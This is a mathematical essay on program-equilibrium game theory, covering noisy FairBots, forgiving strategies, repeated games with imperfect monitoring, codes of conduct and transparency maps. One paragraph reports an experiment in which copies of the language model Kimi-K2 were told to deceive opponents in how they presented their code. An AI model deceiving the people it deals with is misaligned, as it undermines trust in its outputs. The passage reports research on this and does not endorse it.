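As with other programs that copy noisy readings, each false defection lowers the player's net payoff because the opponent's responsiveness is above 1/3. A noisy FairBot's responsiveness is (1−ε)(1−2η), which is 0.88 at ε = 0.1 and η = 0.01.

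The equilibrium therefore fails at every positive error rate. When the error rate is very small, however, the payoffs of two FairBots change little and the gain from switching is just as small, so a player who ignored gains of a hundredth of a point would keep the FairBot.

### A forgiving version

The remedy is again to forgive just enough defections. If the program forgives each defection it reads with probability g, its responsiveness is (1−ε)(1−2η)(1−g), and the opponent is indifferent when

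(1−ε)(1−2η)(1−g) = 1/3.

With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.01 this gives g = 0.62. The recursion changes in one place, since the program now defects only if it simulates the opponent, reads a defection and does not forgive it. Let L be the probability that it defects. Then

L = (1−ε)(1−g)[η + (1−2η)L].

Substituting the indifference condition gives

L = η / (2(1−2η)).

With η = 0.01, two forgiving programs each defect in 0.51% of games and earn 1.99. These figures do not depend on ε. A longer chain of simulations contains more misreadings, but at ε = 0.1 a run that reads a defection passes it on only 38% of the time, so mistakes made deep in the chain rarely affect the move actually played.

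The loss in payoff is η/(1−2η), which is at most three times the error rate wherever the equilibrium exists. Unlike the FairBot pair, these programs form an equilibrium at that error rate, because every program earns 1.99 against one of them.

The forgiving program cooperates even with a program that always defects, about two times in three whatever the value of ε, and loses 0.66 on average. An ordinary FairBot with ε = 0.1 would cooperate with that defector 11% of the time. The equilibrium is also not strict, because a player could submit a defecting program instead of the forgiving one and get exactly the same payoff. A player who chose carelessly between the two would lower the other player's payoff by 2.65.

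A program can be partly forgiving. The table compares several values of g at ε = 0.1 and η = 0.01. Its last column shows how often the reader would have to mistake a defector for a cooperator before the defector earned as much as each member of the pair.

| Forgiveness g | Payoff to each of two such programs | Payoff from always cooperating with one | Payoff from always defecting against one | Misreading that a defector needs |
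|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.85 | 1.97 | 0.33 | 57% |
| 0.1 | 1.92 | 1.98 | 0.59 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 1.97 | 1.98 | 1.13 | 45% |
| 0.62 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 1% |

Only the last row is an exact equilibrium. But at g = 0.3 a player can gain at most 0.014 by switching, and defecting is clearly worse than cooperating. A player unsure of the error rate should probably prefer g = 0.3, because exact indifference between cooperating and defecting leaves no margin for a wrong estimate. If a program is tuned for η = 0.01 and the true rate is 0.02, its responsiveness is slightly below 1/3, and its opponent earns 0.02 more by always defecting than by always cooperating.

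Cooperating outright more often has the same effect as forgiving more often, because these formulas depend on ε and g only through the product (1−ε)(1−g). A plain FairBot with ε = 0.66 therefore behaves just like the forgiving program in the last row. It also runs half a simulation on average, while the program with ε = 0.1 runs nine. In this model, combining a small ε with generous forgiveness has no advantage over using a larger ε, and it takes longer.

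### Where no amount of forgiveness works

Forgiveness can only lower responsiveness, so if (1−ε)(1−2η) is below 1/3, no g satisfies the condition. The opponent's best reply is then to defect, even against a program that forgives nothing. The highest error rate η that avoids this is about 1/3 for very small ε, 31% at ε = 0.1, 17% at ε = 0.5 and 0 at ε = 2/3.

Cooperation declines substantially before that point. Two forgiving programs each defect by mistake in 6% of games at η = 0.1, 17% at η = 0.2 and 38% at η = 0.3. The rate approaches one half as η approaches 1/3, beyond which the cooperative equilibrium disappears. For a general benefit b and cost c, the probability of defecting is cη/((b−c)(1−2η)), so programs defect less often when the benefit of cooperation is larger relative to its cost.

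### Published counterparts

The closest published results concern tit for tat, the repeated-game strategy that FairBot imitates. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that tit for tat's performance "deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels" and that some unconditional generosity repairs it. So little noise can do this much harm because of the order of limits. However low the error rate, an error has time to occur in a long enough repeated game, as it does in a chain with a small enough ε.

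Molander adds that a player can be generous without risking exploitation. In the one-shot game, this is true of the forgiving program only in the sense that a defector earns no more than a cooperator would. The forgiving program still does badly against the defector.

A chain of simulations most resembles an alternating game, in which players take turns responding to each other's latest move. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied such a game with noise for 26 simple strategies. Their main case uses the running payoffs, a 5% error rate and 100 rounds. They note that after one mistake, two tit-for-tat players keep defecting until another mistake happens. Mistakes cancel in pairs in the same way in the chain. Their populations usually settled into one of three equilibria. Two are uncooperative and strict. The third is a mixture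 of cooperative strategies dominated by one called Forgiver, and here too the cooperative equilibrium under noise is not strict.

*Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) examines errors in carrying out moves. It finds that among deterministic strategies that respond only to the opponent's last move, any error eliminates the advantage that repetition gives to cooperation. Among strategies that respond probabilistically, conditions for cooperation worsen steadily as errors become more common.

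The forgiving program fixes its opponent's payoff, and game theorists call a strategy that does this an equalizer. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) shows that, within one family of cooperative strategies, play recovers from an error sooner the closer the strategy is to an equalizer. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* identifies a class of equalizer norms for noisy reputation systems, under which every deviating strategy earns the same payoff.

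### Cooperating without running the chain

A program might also avoid the errors by skipping the readings. In Oesterheld's interview for the podcast AXRP, Filan objected that two FairBots with a small ε waste time going back and forth. Oesterheld replied that a clever compiler could analyse the two programs before running them. It would find that some run at the bottom of the chain cooperates and that every run above it copies that action, so it could replace the chain with the instruction to cooperate.

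Oesterheld proposed this to save time, but it would also remove the misreadings. Two FairBots that recognised each other in this way would earn 2 each. A program that the compiler did not recognise would face an ordinary noisy FairBot and earn at most 1.97 when ε = 0.1 and η = 0.01, so the pair would be an equilibrium without any forgiveness. The difficulty would then be for the compiler to recognise FairBots written in different ways without mistaking a defector for one.

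### Errors that are not independent

Independent errors are relatively easy to reduce. A program could read the output of each simulated run three times and take the majority result, which would cut an error rate of 1% to 0.03%. At ε = 0.01, this would raise the probability that two FairBots each cooperate from 67% to 97%. Running the opponent three times would not work, because new simulations would then start faster than old ones ended. Three readings are no better than one if whatever caused the first mistake also causes the other two.

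One-sided errors can do more damage than symmetric ones. Suppose a FairBot sometimes reads cooperation as defection but never the reverse, perhaps because it counts a crashed simulation as a defection. Nothing in the chain then turns a defection back into cooperation, and the probability of cooperating is ε/(ε + η(1−ε)). At η = 0.01, this is 92% for ε = 0.1, 50% for ε = 0.01 and 9% for ε = 0.001. The forgiving version still works, with a loss of about 0.5% as before.

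If the program's only error is to misread defection as cooperation, two FairBots lose nothing, because the chain starts with cooperation and this error cannot turn it into defection. They also remain an equilibrium at ε = 0.1 as long as the program makes this mistake less than 63% of the time. A designer can therefore protect a FairBot's cooperation by having it count doubtful readings as cooperation, provided that opponents cannot produce doubtful readings at will.

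Errors that all runs share do much less harm than independent ones. Suppose a fault inverts every reading by both programs in 1% of games, and the other 99% have no errors. In a faulty game, a FairBot defects if its chain has an odd number of readings, which happens just under half the time. At ε = 0.01, it therefore defects in about 0.5% of all games, compared with 33% when errors are independent. A program can also correct such a fault by simulating a program that always cooperates. If it reads a defection, it inverts its reading of the opponent. Without this correction the pair would not be an equilibrium, because an opponent could run the same test and defect only in the games where a FairBot reads defection as cooperation.

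Whether the two players' mistakes coincide affects average payoffs in the pirates' game but not in the running game. It also matters when players judge one another through third parties. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes how private, noisy judgements lead people to disagree about someone's reputation, and how those disagreements can spread. A central authority that assigned reputations publicly would also make mistakes, but everyone would act on the same ones.

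Mistakes can also spread between games. Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues conclude in *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* (2018) that players need to be more forgiving when what happens in one repeated game affects how they act in another.

### Misreading particular programs

A reader may consistently misread some programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The most accurate model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings.

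These models predicted what the code would do without running it, and newer models may be more accurate, so the figures are only a rough guide to η. With an independent error rate of 12%, two FairBots with ε = 0.1 would cooperate 66% of the time, and two forgiving programs 92%. But a model's mistakes about code are unlikely to be independent. If it misjudges a program once, it may well misjudge that program every time, so some pairs of programs always fail to cooperate and others always cooperate. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also found that models were significantly less accurate on programs that randomise, as the forgiving program does.

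### Errors that an opponent causes

The forgiving program is most vulnerable to an opponent who can influence the error rate. At g = 0.62, it is indifferent between cooperators and defectors only if it misreads both equally often. A defector that raises its chance of being taken for a cooperator from 1% to 10% earns 2.08 against it, more than the 1.99 that honest programs can earn. The same trick earns 0.57 against an ordinary FairBot with ε = 0.1. Forgiveness therefore sacrifices the protection against disguised defectors that made simulation attractive. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* acknowledges a similar weakness in forgiving strategies for repeated games, where an apparent mistake may be deliberate.

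Some tests let the opponent guarantee a wrong result. An undated forum post, *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, describes a program that tries to avoid chains of simulations by running its opponent against an unconditional cooperator instead of against the program itself. The program cooperates if the opponent cooperates in this test. The post then gives a counter-program that calls whatever program it faces with an empty input. An unconditional cooperator ignores its input and cooperates, so the counter-program cooperates too. The testing program crashes when it tries to run the empty input as an opponent, so the counter-program defects. The counter-program therefore passes every test but defects in every real game against the testing program, earning 3 each time. FairBot avoids this particular trap by simulating the opponent against FairBot itself.

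In another experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of the language model Kimi-K2 write programs for repeated games, and each copy could read the code its opponent had submitted in the previous round. They told some copies to deceive where it helped, including in how they presented their code. These copies attempted exploitation more often than the others and were the only ones to use feints, but they did not substantially outscore their opponents. However, the opponents could rewrite their programs after each round, which a FairBot in a one-shot game cannot do.

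## What repeated games with imperfect monitoring imply

A program that simulates its opponent and sometimes misreads the result is much like a player in a repeated game who sees past moves with error. Economists call this observation of past moves *monitoring*. Monitoring is public if all players see the same signal of each round, even when it is wrong, and private if each player sees a separate signal and doesn't know what the others saw. How players can punish a defection depends on whether monitoring is public or private.

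### Punishing players who did nothing wrong

Green and Porter (1984) studied a cartel whose members see the market price but not one another's output. A low price may mean that a member has secretly produced more than agreed, or only that demand was weak. In their equilibrium, a low price starts a price war, after which the cartel resumes. No member ever cheats, so weak demand sets off every price war. The members know this but fight anyway, because cheating would be profitable if low prices had no consequences.

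A short calculation gives the cost of such punishments in the running dilemma. Suppose that after each round both players hear or don't hear one common alarm, which sounds with probability a if both cooperated and d if one of them defected. After an alarm they stop cooperating for good with a probability just high enough to deter defection. If they are patient enough for this to work, each earns on average

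2 − a/(d − a)

per round. With a = 0.1 and d = 0.9 this is about 1.88. Greater patience does not reduce the loss. Patient players can break off cooperation less often after an alarm, but each break costs them more.

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) showed how to avoid this loss when the signal also indicates who deviated. The suspect then gives up some future payoff to the other player, so the punishment doesn't reduce their combined payoff. Suppose the players aim at 1.9 each per round, and everybody sees each move with a 10% chance of error. After a reading that player 1 defected, they continue with a plan worth 1.88 per round to player 1 and 1.92 to player 2. If the game continues after each round with probability 0.99, player 1's loss of 0.02 per round adds up to about 2, which is enough to deter a defection that gains 1 once.

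Their folk theorem states that sufficiently patient players can reach any feasible payoffs strictly above the individually rational minimum. *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Ely, Hörner and Olszewski, 2004) summarises the theorem's condition as sufficiently rich information. The signals must respond to each player's deviations, and must respond differently depending on who deviated. A market price fails the second requirement if extra output from any firm lowers it in the same way.

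### When players see different things

Private monitoring makes punishment harder to coordinate. Suppose both players use grim trigger, the game continues with probability 0.9, and each player independently misreads 1% of moves. Both cooperate in the first round, but player 1 reads a defection. Player 1 knows the reading must be an error, because grim trigger starts by cooperating, and that player 2 almost certainly read cooperation. Punishing earns player 1 about 3 over the rest of the game, because player 2 soon punishes in return, while ignoring the reading earns about 17.

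Player 1 therefore ignores a private signal of defection in the first round, just as Bagwell's follower ignores a surprising reading. As a result, a real defection in that round would also go unpunished. If the signal were public, player 1 would know that player 2 had seen it too and was about to defect, so player 1's best reply would be to defect.

*Instability of Belief-free Equilibria* (Heller, 2017) cites a 1991 theorem by Hitoshi Matsushima on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. If errors are independent and players ignore information that has no bearing on their payoffs, the only equilibrium without randomisation is permanent defection.

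Sekiguchi (1997) solved this problem through randomisation. Each player has a small chance of defecting from the start, so a reading of defection may well be true. In the running dilemma with 1% errors and a continuation probability of 0.35, each player defects permanently with probability 4% and otherwise plays grim trigger. A cooperator who reads a defection in the first round thinks it 81% likely that the opponent is a permanent defector, so defecting is the best reply. Each player earns about 1.87 per round. With a continuation probability of 0.9, players would have too much to lose from punishing by mistake. They can solve this by splitting the rounds into ten separate games, with rounds 1, 11, 21 and so on forming the first game, and rounds 2, 12, 22 and so on the second. Each game then has a continuation probability of 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 0.35.

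Players may also receive private signals that nearly always agree. *Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring* (Mailath and Morris, 1999) shows that grim trigger often fails even then, because one disagreement about the past can put two players permanently at odds. Equilibria survive if behaviour depends only on a finite stretch of past signals. *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring* (Mailath and Morris, 2006) adds that players can always coordinate if there is a fixed limit on how far back they look. An ε-grounded πBot looks back one step, whereas a time-step program with grim trigger looks back to the beginning.

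### Generous tit for tat

Players can also choose strategies that make it unnecessary to guess what the other saw. Generous tit for tat cooperates after reading cooperation, and after reading a defection it still cooperates with probability g. Let δ be the chance that the game continues. Cooperating costs a player 1 now and raises the opponent's chance of cooperating in the next round by (1−2η)(1−g), so the player is indifferent in every round when

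δ(1−2η)(1−g) = 1/3.

When there are no errors and the game almost always continues, g is about 2/3. If δ = 1−ε, this is the condition for the forgiving ε-grounded program, which is generous tit for tat played within a single game. Each player's average payoff is 2 − η/(1−2η), the same as under a public alarm with a = η and d = 1−η, so private readings don't lower these players' payoffs any further.

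Ely and Välimäki (2002) and Piccione (2002) used strategies of this kind to prove a folk theorem for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma under private monitoring when players are patient and errors are rare. Ely and colleagues call such equilibria *belief-free* because each player's strategy is optimal whatever the opponent has seen. If two belief-free equilibria leave the same moves optimal in each round, player 1 can follow one and player 2 the other, and the result is also an equilibrium. In most games other than the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, these strategies support only some of the payoffs in the folk theorem, even as the errors vanish.

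Later work relaxed the requirement that errors be rare. Matsushima showed in 2002 that independent and barely informative signals are enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma if players add a review phase, in which they judge many rounds together. Sugaya (2022), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, proved a folk theorem for almost all two-player games, without communication or public randomisation, if each player can receive enough different signals. A program that records only "cooperate" or "defect" may not distinguish enough signals to meet this condition.

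### The objection to exact indifference

Block and Levine (2012), in *Codes of Conduct, Private Information, and Repeated Games*, criticize equilibria under noisy monitoring for relying on "elaborately calibrated indifference", which players would find hard to achieve and observers are unlikely to see. In generous tit for tat, for example, no player has a positive reason to forgive at the required rate.

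Heller proves that a belief-free equilibrium is never evolutionarily stable unless it merely repeats an equilibrium of the one-shot game. The forgiving program with η = 0.01 shows why. Permanent defectors earn as much against it as other forgivers do, but a forgiver loses 0.66 against a defector, while a defector loses nothing. Defectors therefore earn more on average, however few there are, and they take over.

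Heller combines this with a 2013 result by Sugaya and Takahashi, who found that in general only belief-free equilibria survive small changes in the monitoring. Together, the results suggest that defection is the only outcome in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that withstands small changes both in the monitoring and in how opponents behave. But cooperation can be stable if the players' private signals are sufficiently correlated, or if the players can tell each other without error what they saw. Heller leaves open whether some other mechanism could make cooperation stable when the signals are independent.

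This instability matters most where people copy successful programs. Two players who each submit a program once do not face an invasion, but nothing makes them choose the forgiving program either.

There is also some evidence that people don't behave as the theory describes. Heller cites an experiment by Matsushima, Tanaka and Toyama (2013) in which subjects retaliated more severely when monitoring was more accurate. Generous tit for tat requires less severe retaliation when monitoring is more accurate, since g has to rise as η falls.

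### How people play under noise

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, play a series of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with changing partners. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8. In most sessions, a computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Both players saw the move actually made, so monitoring was public, but a player could not tell whether the partner had intended it.

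The benefit of cooperation was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times the cost. At 1.5, where permanent defection is the only equilibrium, subjects cooperated 32% of the time in the last four games of a session. At the higher ratios they cooperated 49%, 61% and 59% of the time. The researchers also varied the error rate at the ratio of 4:

| Chance that a move is reversed | Cooperation overall | Cooperation right after a partner's first defection | Return to cooperation after punishing |
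|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Errors made subjects more lenient, and many wrote afterwards that they had attributed a first defection to chance. An error rate of 1/8 measurably reduced cooperation, but a rate of 1/16 did not.

The most common cooperative strategies waited for two or three defections before responding. Subjects mostly did not forgive at random, as generous tit for tat does. Strategies that look back no more than one round accounted for 33% of play with errors and 76% without. There was no sign of win-stay, lose-switch, although it is an equilibrium at the ratio of 4.

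Plain tit for tat was never an equilibrium in these noisy games. At ratios of 2 and above, a player does better against it by always cooperating, and the same is true against a noisy FairBot. A version of grim trigger that defects forever after two consecutive rounds with a defection is an equilibrium at the ratio of 4, but only because errors make a single defection risky. A mistake in the next round would end cooperation for good.

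These figures describe people who were still learning. An estimated 23% always defected at the ratio of 4 and the higher error rate, although cooperative strategies earned more. In *It's Payback Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues reanalysed the data and attributed most of the apparent tit for tat to Payback, a similar strategy that can be an equilibrium. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists one successful replication of *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, carried out by Camerer and colleagues in 2016.

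### Codes of conduct

Block and Levine avoid the need for indifference by giving players a second source of information. They extend Levine and Pesendorfer's self-recognition model. Each player adopts a *code of conduct*, a complete plan for how everybody should play, and receives a noisy private signal of whether the other has adopted the same code. The signal is "different" with probability p if the codes match and q if they do not.

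Suppose the players meet once, with the running payoffs instead of Block and Levine's. A code that cooperates on "same" and defects on "different" is an equilibrium if q is at least 1/3 + 2p/3. With no false alarms (p = 0), this is the usual threshold of 1/3.

If they play twice and see each other's moves correctly, with p still 0, then without the signal both players would defect in the last round and so would have no reason to cooperate in the first. With the signal, the code is to defect in both rounds if it reads "different", and to cooperate and then copy the other's first move if it reads "same". The best deviation is to cooperate and then defect. It earns 5 if the signal misses it and −1 if the signal catches it, while following the code earns 4, so a detection rate of 1/6 is enough to sustain cooperation.

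Over T rounds, for T of 2 or more, a code that plays grim trigger on "same" needs a detection rate of only

1/(2T + 2),

which is 4.5% for ten rounds and 0.5% for a hundred. A player who plans to defect in the last round has a different code from the outset. If the signal reveals this, the player loses the gains from every round.

Block and Levine suggest that a program might compare a random sample of lines from the opponent's text with its own. If the programs have 1,000 lines and differ in one, a sample of 20 lines includes the differing line 2% of the time. By the formula above, that detection rate is enough for cooperation over 24 rounds or more.

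Block and Levine's general result concerns approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating. Simple strategies under noisy monitoring often form such equilibria. A small chance of detection, followed by a punishment larger than the gain, can turn an approximate equilibrium into a *strict* one, where every deviation makes the deviator worse off. Block and Levine prove that in a broad class of repeated games with private monitoring, patient players can approach a large set of cooperative payoffs in this way. The chance of detection can be very small, and it need not grow as the game becomes longer and the codes more complicated.

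False alarms limit how players can punish. If false alarms occur at a fixed rate, players will regularly have to punish somebody who followed the code. They would be tempted to skip a punishment that hurt them as much as it hurt the suspect, so the punishment must fall mainly on the suspect.

The same idea gives people a reason to tell the truth. In one example, a young person decides whether to give a gift to an older partner, who later reports as a witness on how the young person behaved. Reporting slightly lowers the witness's payoff. But somebody who does not intend to report honestly has a different code, and a giver may notice this earlier and withhold a gift. Honest reporting is then strictly better if the signal is accurate enough relative to the loss from reporting. *A folk theorem with codes of conduct and communication* (Block and Levine, 2017) extends the theory to groups in which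 only some members receive informative signals and share them through public messages.

### How far the analogy holds

The results on generous tit for tat provably carry over to one-step programs. In the running dilemma, payoffs depend only on how often each player cooperates. A repeated game with continuation probability 1−ε weights its rounds the same way the chain of simulations does, so a forgiving program and its opponent earn exactly what they would earn per round in the repeated game. The comparison with defectors that illustrates Heller's objection also applies, because it used the one-shot payoffs.

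Public monitoring corresponds to errors that all programs share. Cooper and colleagues' theorem linking program games to repeated games assumes correct readings, but its argument should extend to shared errors if the common random sequence determines them. Every program then records the same wrong move at the same time step, so all have the same history. The simulated program must not receive the random number that determines an error, because it could then defect exactly when the others would misread it.

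If this extension is right, shared errors remove the need for indifference. For example, time-step programs can play win-stay, lose-switch, cooperating if the two moves recorded for the previous step were the same. With ε = 0.1 and a 1% chance of misreading each move, two such programs earn 1.96 each. The equilibrium is strict, and a permanent defector earns 1.58 against one of them. After a shared misreading, both programs defect once and then return to cooperation unless there is another error.

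Separate errors resemble private monitoring less closely. A repeated game has one past, and each player remembers what they saw of it, whereas each real program in a program game generates its own simulated past with its own errors. A program that does not store its readings may even read the first time step differently at step 4 than its simulated copy did at step 3. The theorems of Sekiguchi, Mailath and Morris, and Sugaya do not cover this case, so they suggest but do not prove that programs with separate errors could cooperate using longer histories.

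The simulated rounds also yield no payoff. This leaves expected payoffs unchanged but affects the outcome of a particular game. A player who gives up 0.02 per round after a misreading will probably get something similar back when the other player is unlucky. In a one-shot game, the player may lose the whole payoff to the same misreading and has no later round in which to recover it.

In a repeated game, ε would measure the players' impatience, which they cannot choose. A programmer can choose ε, so a theorem that requires patient players becomes a reason to make ε small. *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) derives a bound on the strength of incentives that depends on both discounting and the precision of monitoring. But shrinking ε does not change the forgiving program's loss, and it increases a plain FairBot's. Only programs that weigh many readings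 together could benefit from a smaller ε, and they would need more computation.

Choosing ε makes it easier to keep the opponent indifferent. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* examines strategies that remain optimal when the discount factor changes. It finds that this requirement makes randomised moves hard to enforce, and so becomes more restrictive as monitoring gets worse. The forgiving program has less of this problem because its opponent's indifference depends on the ε written in the program's own text, though its author still has to estimate the error rate.

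Finally, binding programs to their policies does not by itself solve the problem of player 1, who read a defection and preferred not to punish it. Errors give every history some chance of occurring, as Fudenberg and colleagues note of their games. A policy that responds badly to any history therefore lowers its player's average payoff, so the player would do better to submit a program without that response.

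Binding does help when the opponent reacts to the program's text, as in Block and Levine's model. To take an example that is not theirs, suppose a FairBot with ε = 0.1 and a 1% error rate compares texts in 5% of its runs and defects if they differ. Two copies earn 1.85 each, as before. A program that always cooperates earned 1.97 against a FairBot without this check, but earns 1.82 against one with it, and no other program does better. The two copies are therefore in equilibrium without any forgiveness. However, two versions of this program with different texts earn only 1.28 each, because every simulated run may also compare the texts and defect.

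## How much a program must learn about its opponent

A program that compares texts in only one run out of twenty learns little about its opponent, but that can be enough to make cooperation an equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues built a general model of such partial knowledge, in which what a program learns can range from nothing to its opponent's exact identity. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* presents an earlier, narrower model of this kind, based on a similarity score.

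### A belief instead of a text

Both players choose from the same finite library of programs, and both know what it contains. Each program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's text. The belief assigns a probability to each program in the library. A *transparency map* specifies which belief a program receives for each possible opponent.

At one extreme, the map produces the same belief whatever program the opponent submits, so the players face the original dilemma. At the other, the belief puts probability 1 on the program the opponent submitted, so they play the ordinary program game.

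The map is deterministic, so a given program produces the same belief in every game. If a defector produces a belief that puts 80% on cooperative programs, it does so every time, so the 80% does not mean that the reader is right 80% of the time.

A program also needs a rule for acting on its beliefs. In the experiments, it works out which programs in the library it would cooperate with if it knew it faced them, and adds up their probabilities. DupocBot includes every program that it can prove would cooperate with it. A program cooperates if the total is at least α, its *caution*. If α is 1, it cooperates only when it is certain that its opponent is one of the programs it included.

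DupocBot can be exploited when its caution is below 1, because the real opponent may not be one of the programs in the total. Each proof is also about an opponent that knows exactly whom it faces, and the real opponent may know less. Suppose two DupocBots with α = 0.5 meet in the library of eight programs described below. The first identifies its opponent exactly, and the second learns nothing. The first proves that a fully informed DupocBot would cooperate, so it cooperates. The second assigns equal probability to all eight programs and would cooperate with three of them. Since 3/8 is below 0.5, it defects, which gives it 3 and the first program −1.

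### Deviations that leave no trace

Duclaux and colleagues prove that some maps rule out cooperation. A player has *undetectable deviations* if, for any program they might submit and any belief it might receive, the library contains another program that produces the same belief in the opponent but takes whichever action the player prefers. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of the program game's pure equilibria are exactly the pure equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

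The proof takes a pair of programs in equilibrium and lets player 1 try a substitution.

1. Player 1 finds the best reply, in the original game, to the action that player 2's program takes.
2. By assumption, some program takes that action on the belief player 1's program now receives, and looks the same to player 2.
3. If player 1 submits this program, player 2's program receives the same belief as before and acts as before. Player 1's own belief depends only on player 2's program, so it does not change either.
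4. Player 1 thus obtains the best reply against an unchanged action. Since the original pair was an equilibrium, this cannot be an improvement, so player 1's original action was already a best reply.

The same argument applies to player 2. Conversely, two programs that always play the actions of an equilibrium of the original game are in equilibrium under any map. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players defect in every pure equilibrium even if only one of them can deviate undetected. That player defects, and the other then does better by defecting than by cooperating alone.

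Black-box testing illustrates the theorem. Suppose player 2 knows only how player 1's program acts on a fixed set of test inputs. Player 1 can submit a program that cooperates on those inputs and defects on all others. Adding more test inputs doesn't help as long as the program can tell the real input from the tests. An unpredictable test works much better. If player 2's program draws one test input at random from the same distribution as the real inputs and copies the action it observes, it treats player 1 as a FairBot would. Player 1 then only lowers its own payoff by defecting on more inputs.

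### Eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues used the running payoffs and a library of eight programs in their experiments. The table gives each program's rule and the programs it cooperates with when it identifies its opponent exactly.

| Program | Rule | Cooperates with |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates | All eight |
| DefectBot | Always defects | None |
| TitForTatBot | Copies what the opponent does against CooperateBot | CooperateBot, TitForTatBot, OBot, DupocBot, CupodBot |
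| DBot | Does the opposite of what the opponent does against DefectBot | All but CooperateBot and DBot |
| OBot | Cooperates if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | CooperateBot |
| EBot | Defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot, and otherwise looks for cooperation with CooperateBot or with a program that copies its opponent | TitForTatBot, OBot, EBot, DupocBot, CupodBot |
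| DupocBot | Defects unless it proves that the opponent cooperates | CooperateBot, TitForTatBot, DupocBot |
| CupodBot | Cooperates unless it proves that the opponent defects | CooperateBot, TitForTatBot, DBot, EBot, DupocBot |

The researchers computed every equilibrium of the resulting game, including those in which players choose programs at random. They used replicator dynamics to see which equilibrium a population would reach. In this model, members of a large population meet at random, and a program's share grows when it earns more than the population average and shrinks when it earns less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) applies the model to the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperators always earn less than the average, so their share falls in every generation.

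When the programs instead identify each other exactly, all 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection is still an equilibrium. DupocBot survived in every run, and CooperateBot and TitForTatBot survived with it in 955 of them. These three programs cooperate with each other and earn 2, but CooperateBot and TitForTatBot depend on DupocBot for protection, because DefectBot, DBot and EBot exploit CooperateBot, and OBot exploits TitForTatBot. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose DupocBot with probability at least 1/9.

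### Raising the transparency

The researchers then used two families of maps to blur the programs' view of each other. Both give a program a belief that puts most weight on its true opponent and less on programs further from it. Behavioural maps measure distance by the number of opponents in the library against which two programs act differently. Syntactic maps count the changes needed to turn one program's code into the other's, relative to the length of the code.

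To compare the two families, the researchers measured transparency, t, as the share of the initial uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes on average. Telling eight equally likely programs apart takes 3 bits of information, so at a transparency of 0.5 the signal provides 1.5 bits on average. They varied t from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, at nine levels of caution. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium, for the six caution levels of 0.5 and above.

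| Caution α | Behavioural maps | Syntactic maps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Once transparency (t) reached a certain threshold, full cooperation became an equilibrium and remained one at every higher level. Simulated populations all cooperated fully from that threshold upward and never below it. With behavioural maps and α = 0.8, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at t = 0.47, and every population cooperated fully at t = 0.48.

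Nearly all populations below the threshold ended in mutual defection. The exceptions occurred in three narrow ranges of transparency under the behavioural maps, such as 0.34 to 0.37 at α = 0.9. There the population cycled endlessly among CupodBot, DupocBot, EBot and TitForTatBot, and about a fifth of encounters ended in mutual cooperation.

### What changes between 0.47 and 0.48

The cause of this jump can be worked out from the programs' published outcomes, although Duclaux and colleagues do not give the calculation. The table shows the total probability each reader assigns to the programs it would cooperate with. At α = 0.8, a reader cooperates if this total is at least 80%.

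| Reader | Actual opponent | Total at t = 0.47 | Total at t = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TitForTatBot | TitForTatBot | 83.6% | 84.1% |
| TitForTatBot | DupocBot | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| DupocBot | TitForTatBot | 79.9% | 80.5% |
| TitForTatBot | OBot | 74.5% | 74.7% |
| DupocBot | DupocBot | 72.2% | 72.9% |

Two TitForTatBots already cooperate at 0.47, but a player can do better by switching to DupocBot. TitForTatBot cooperates with DupocBot, while DupocBot's total for TitForTatBot is just below the 80% it needs to cooperate, so DupocBot defects and earns 3. At 0.48 the total passes 80%, both programs cooperate, and a player no longer gains by switching.

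At this transparency, imperfect reading also protects TitForTatBot from OBot, which would exploit it if both programs knew whom they faced. OBot acts differently from DefectBot against only one of the eight programs, so when TitForTatBot faces OBot, it gives DefectBot enough weight that it defects. This protection eventually disappears as transparency rises. By then, two DupocBots cooperate with each other, having started at a transparency of about 0.58.

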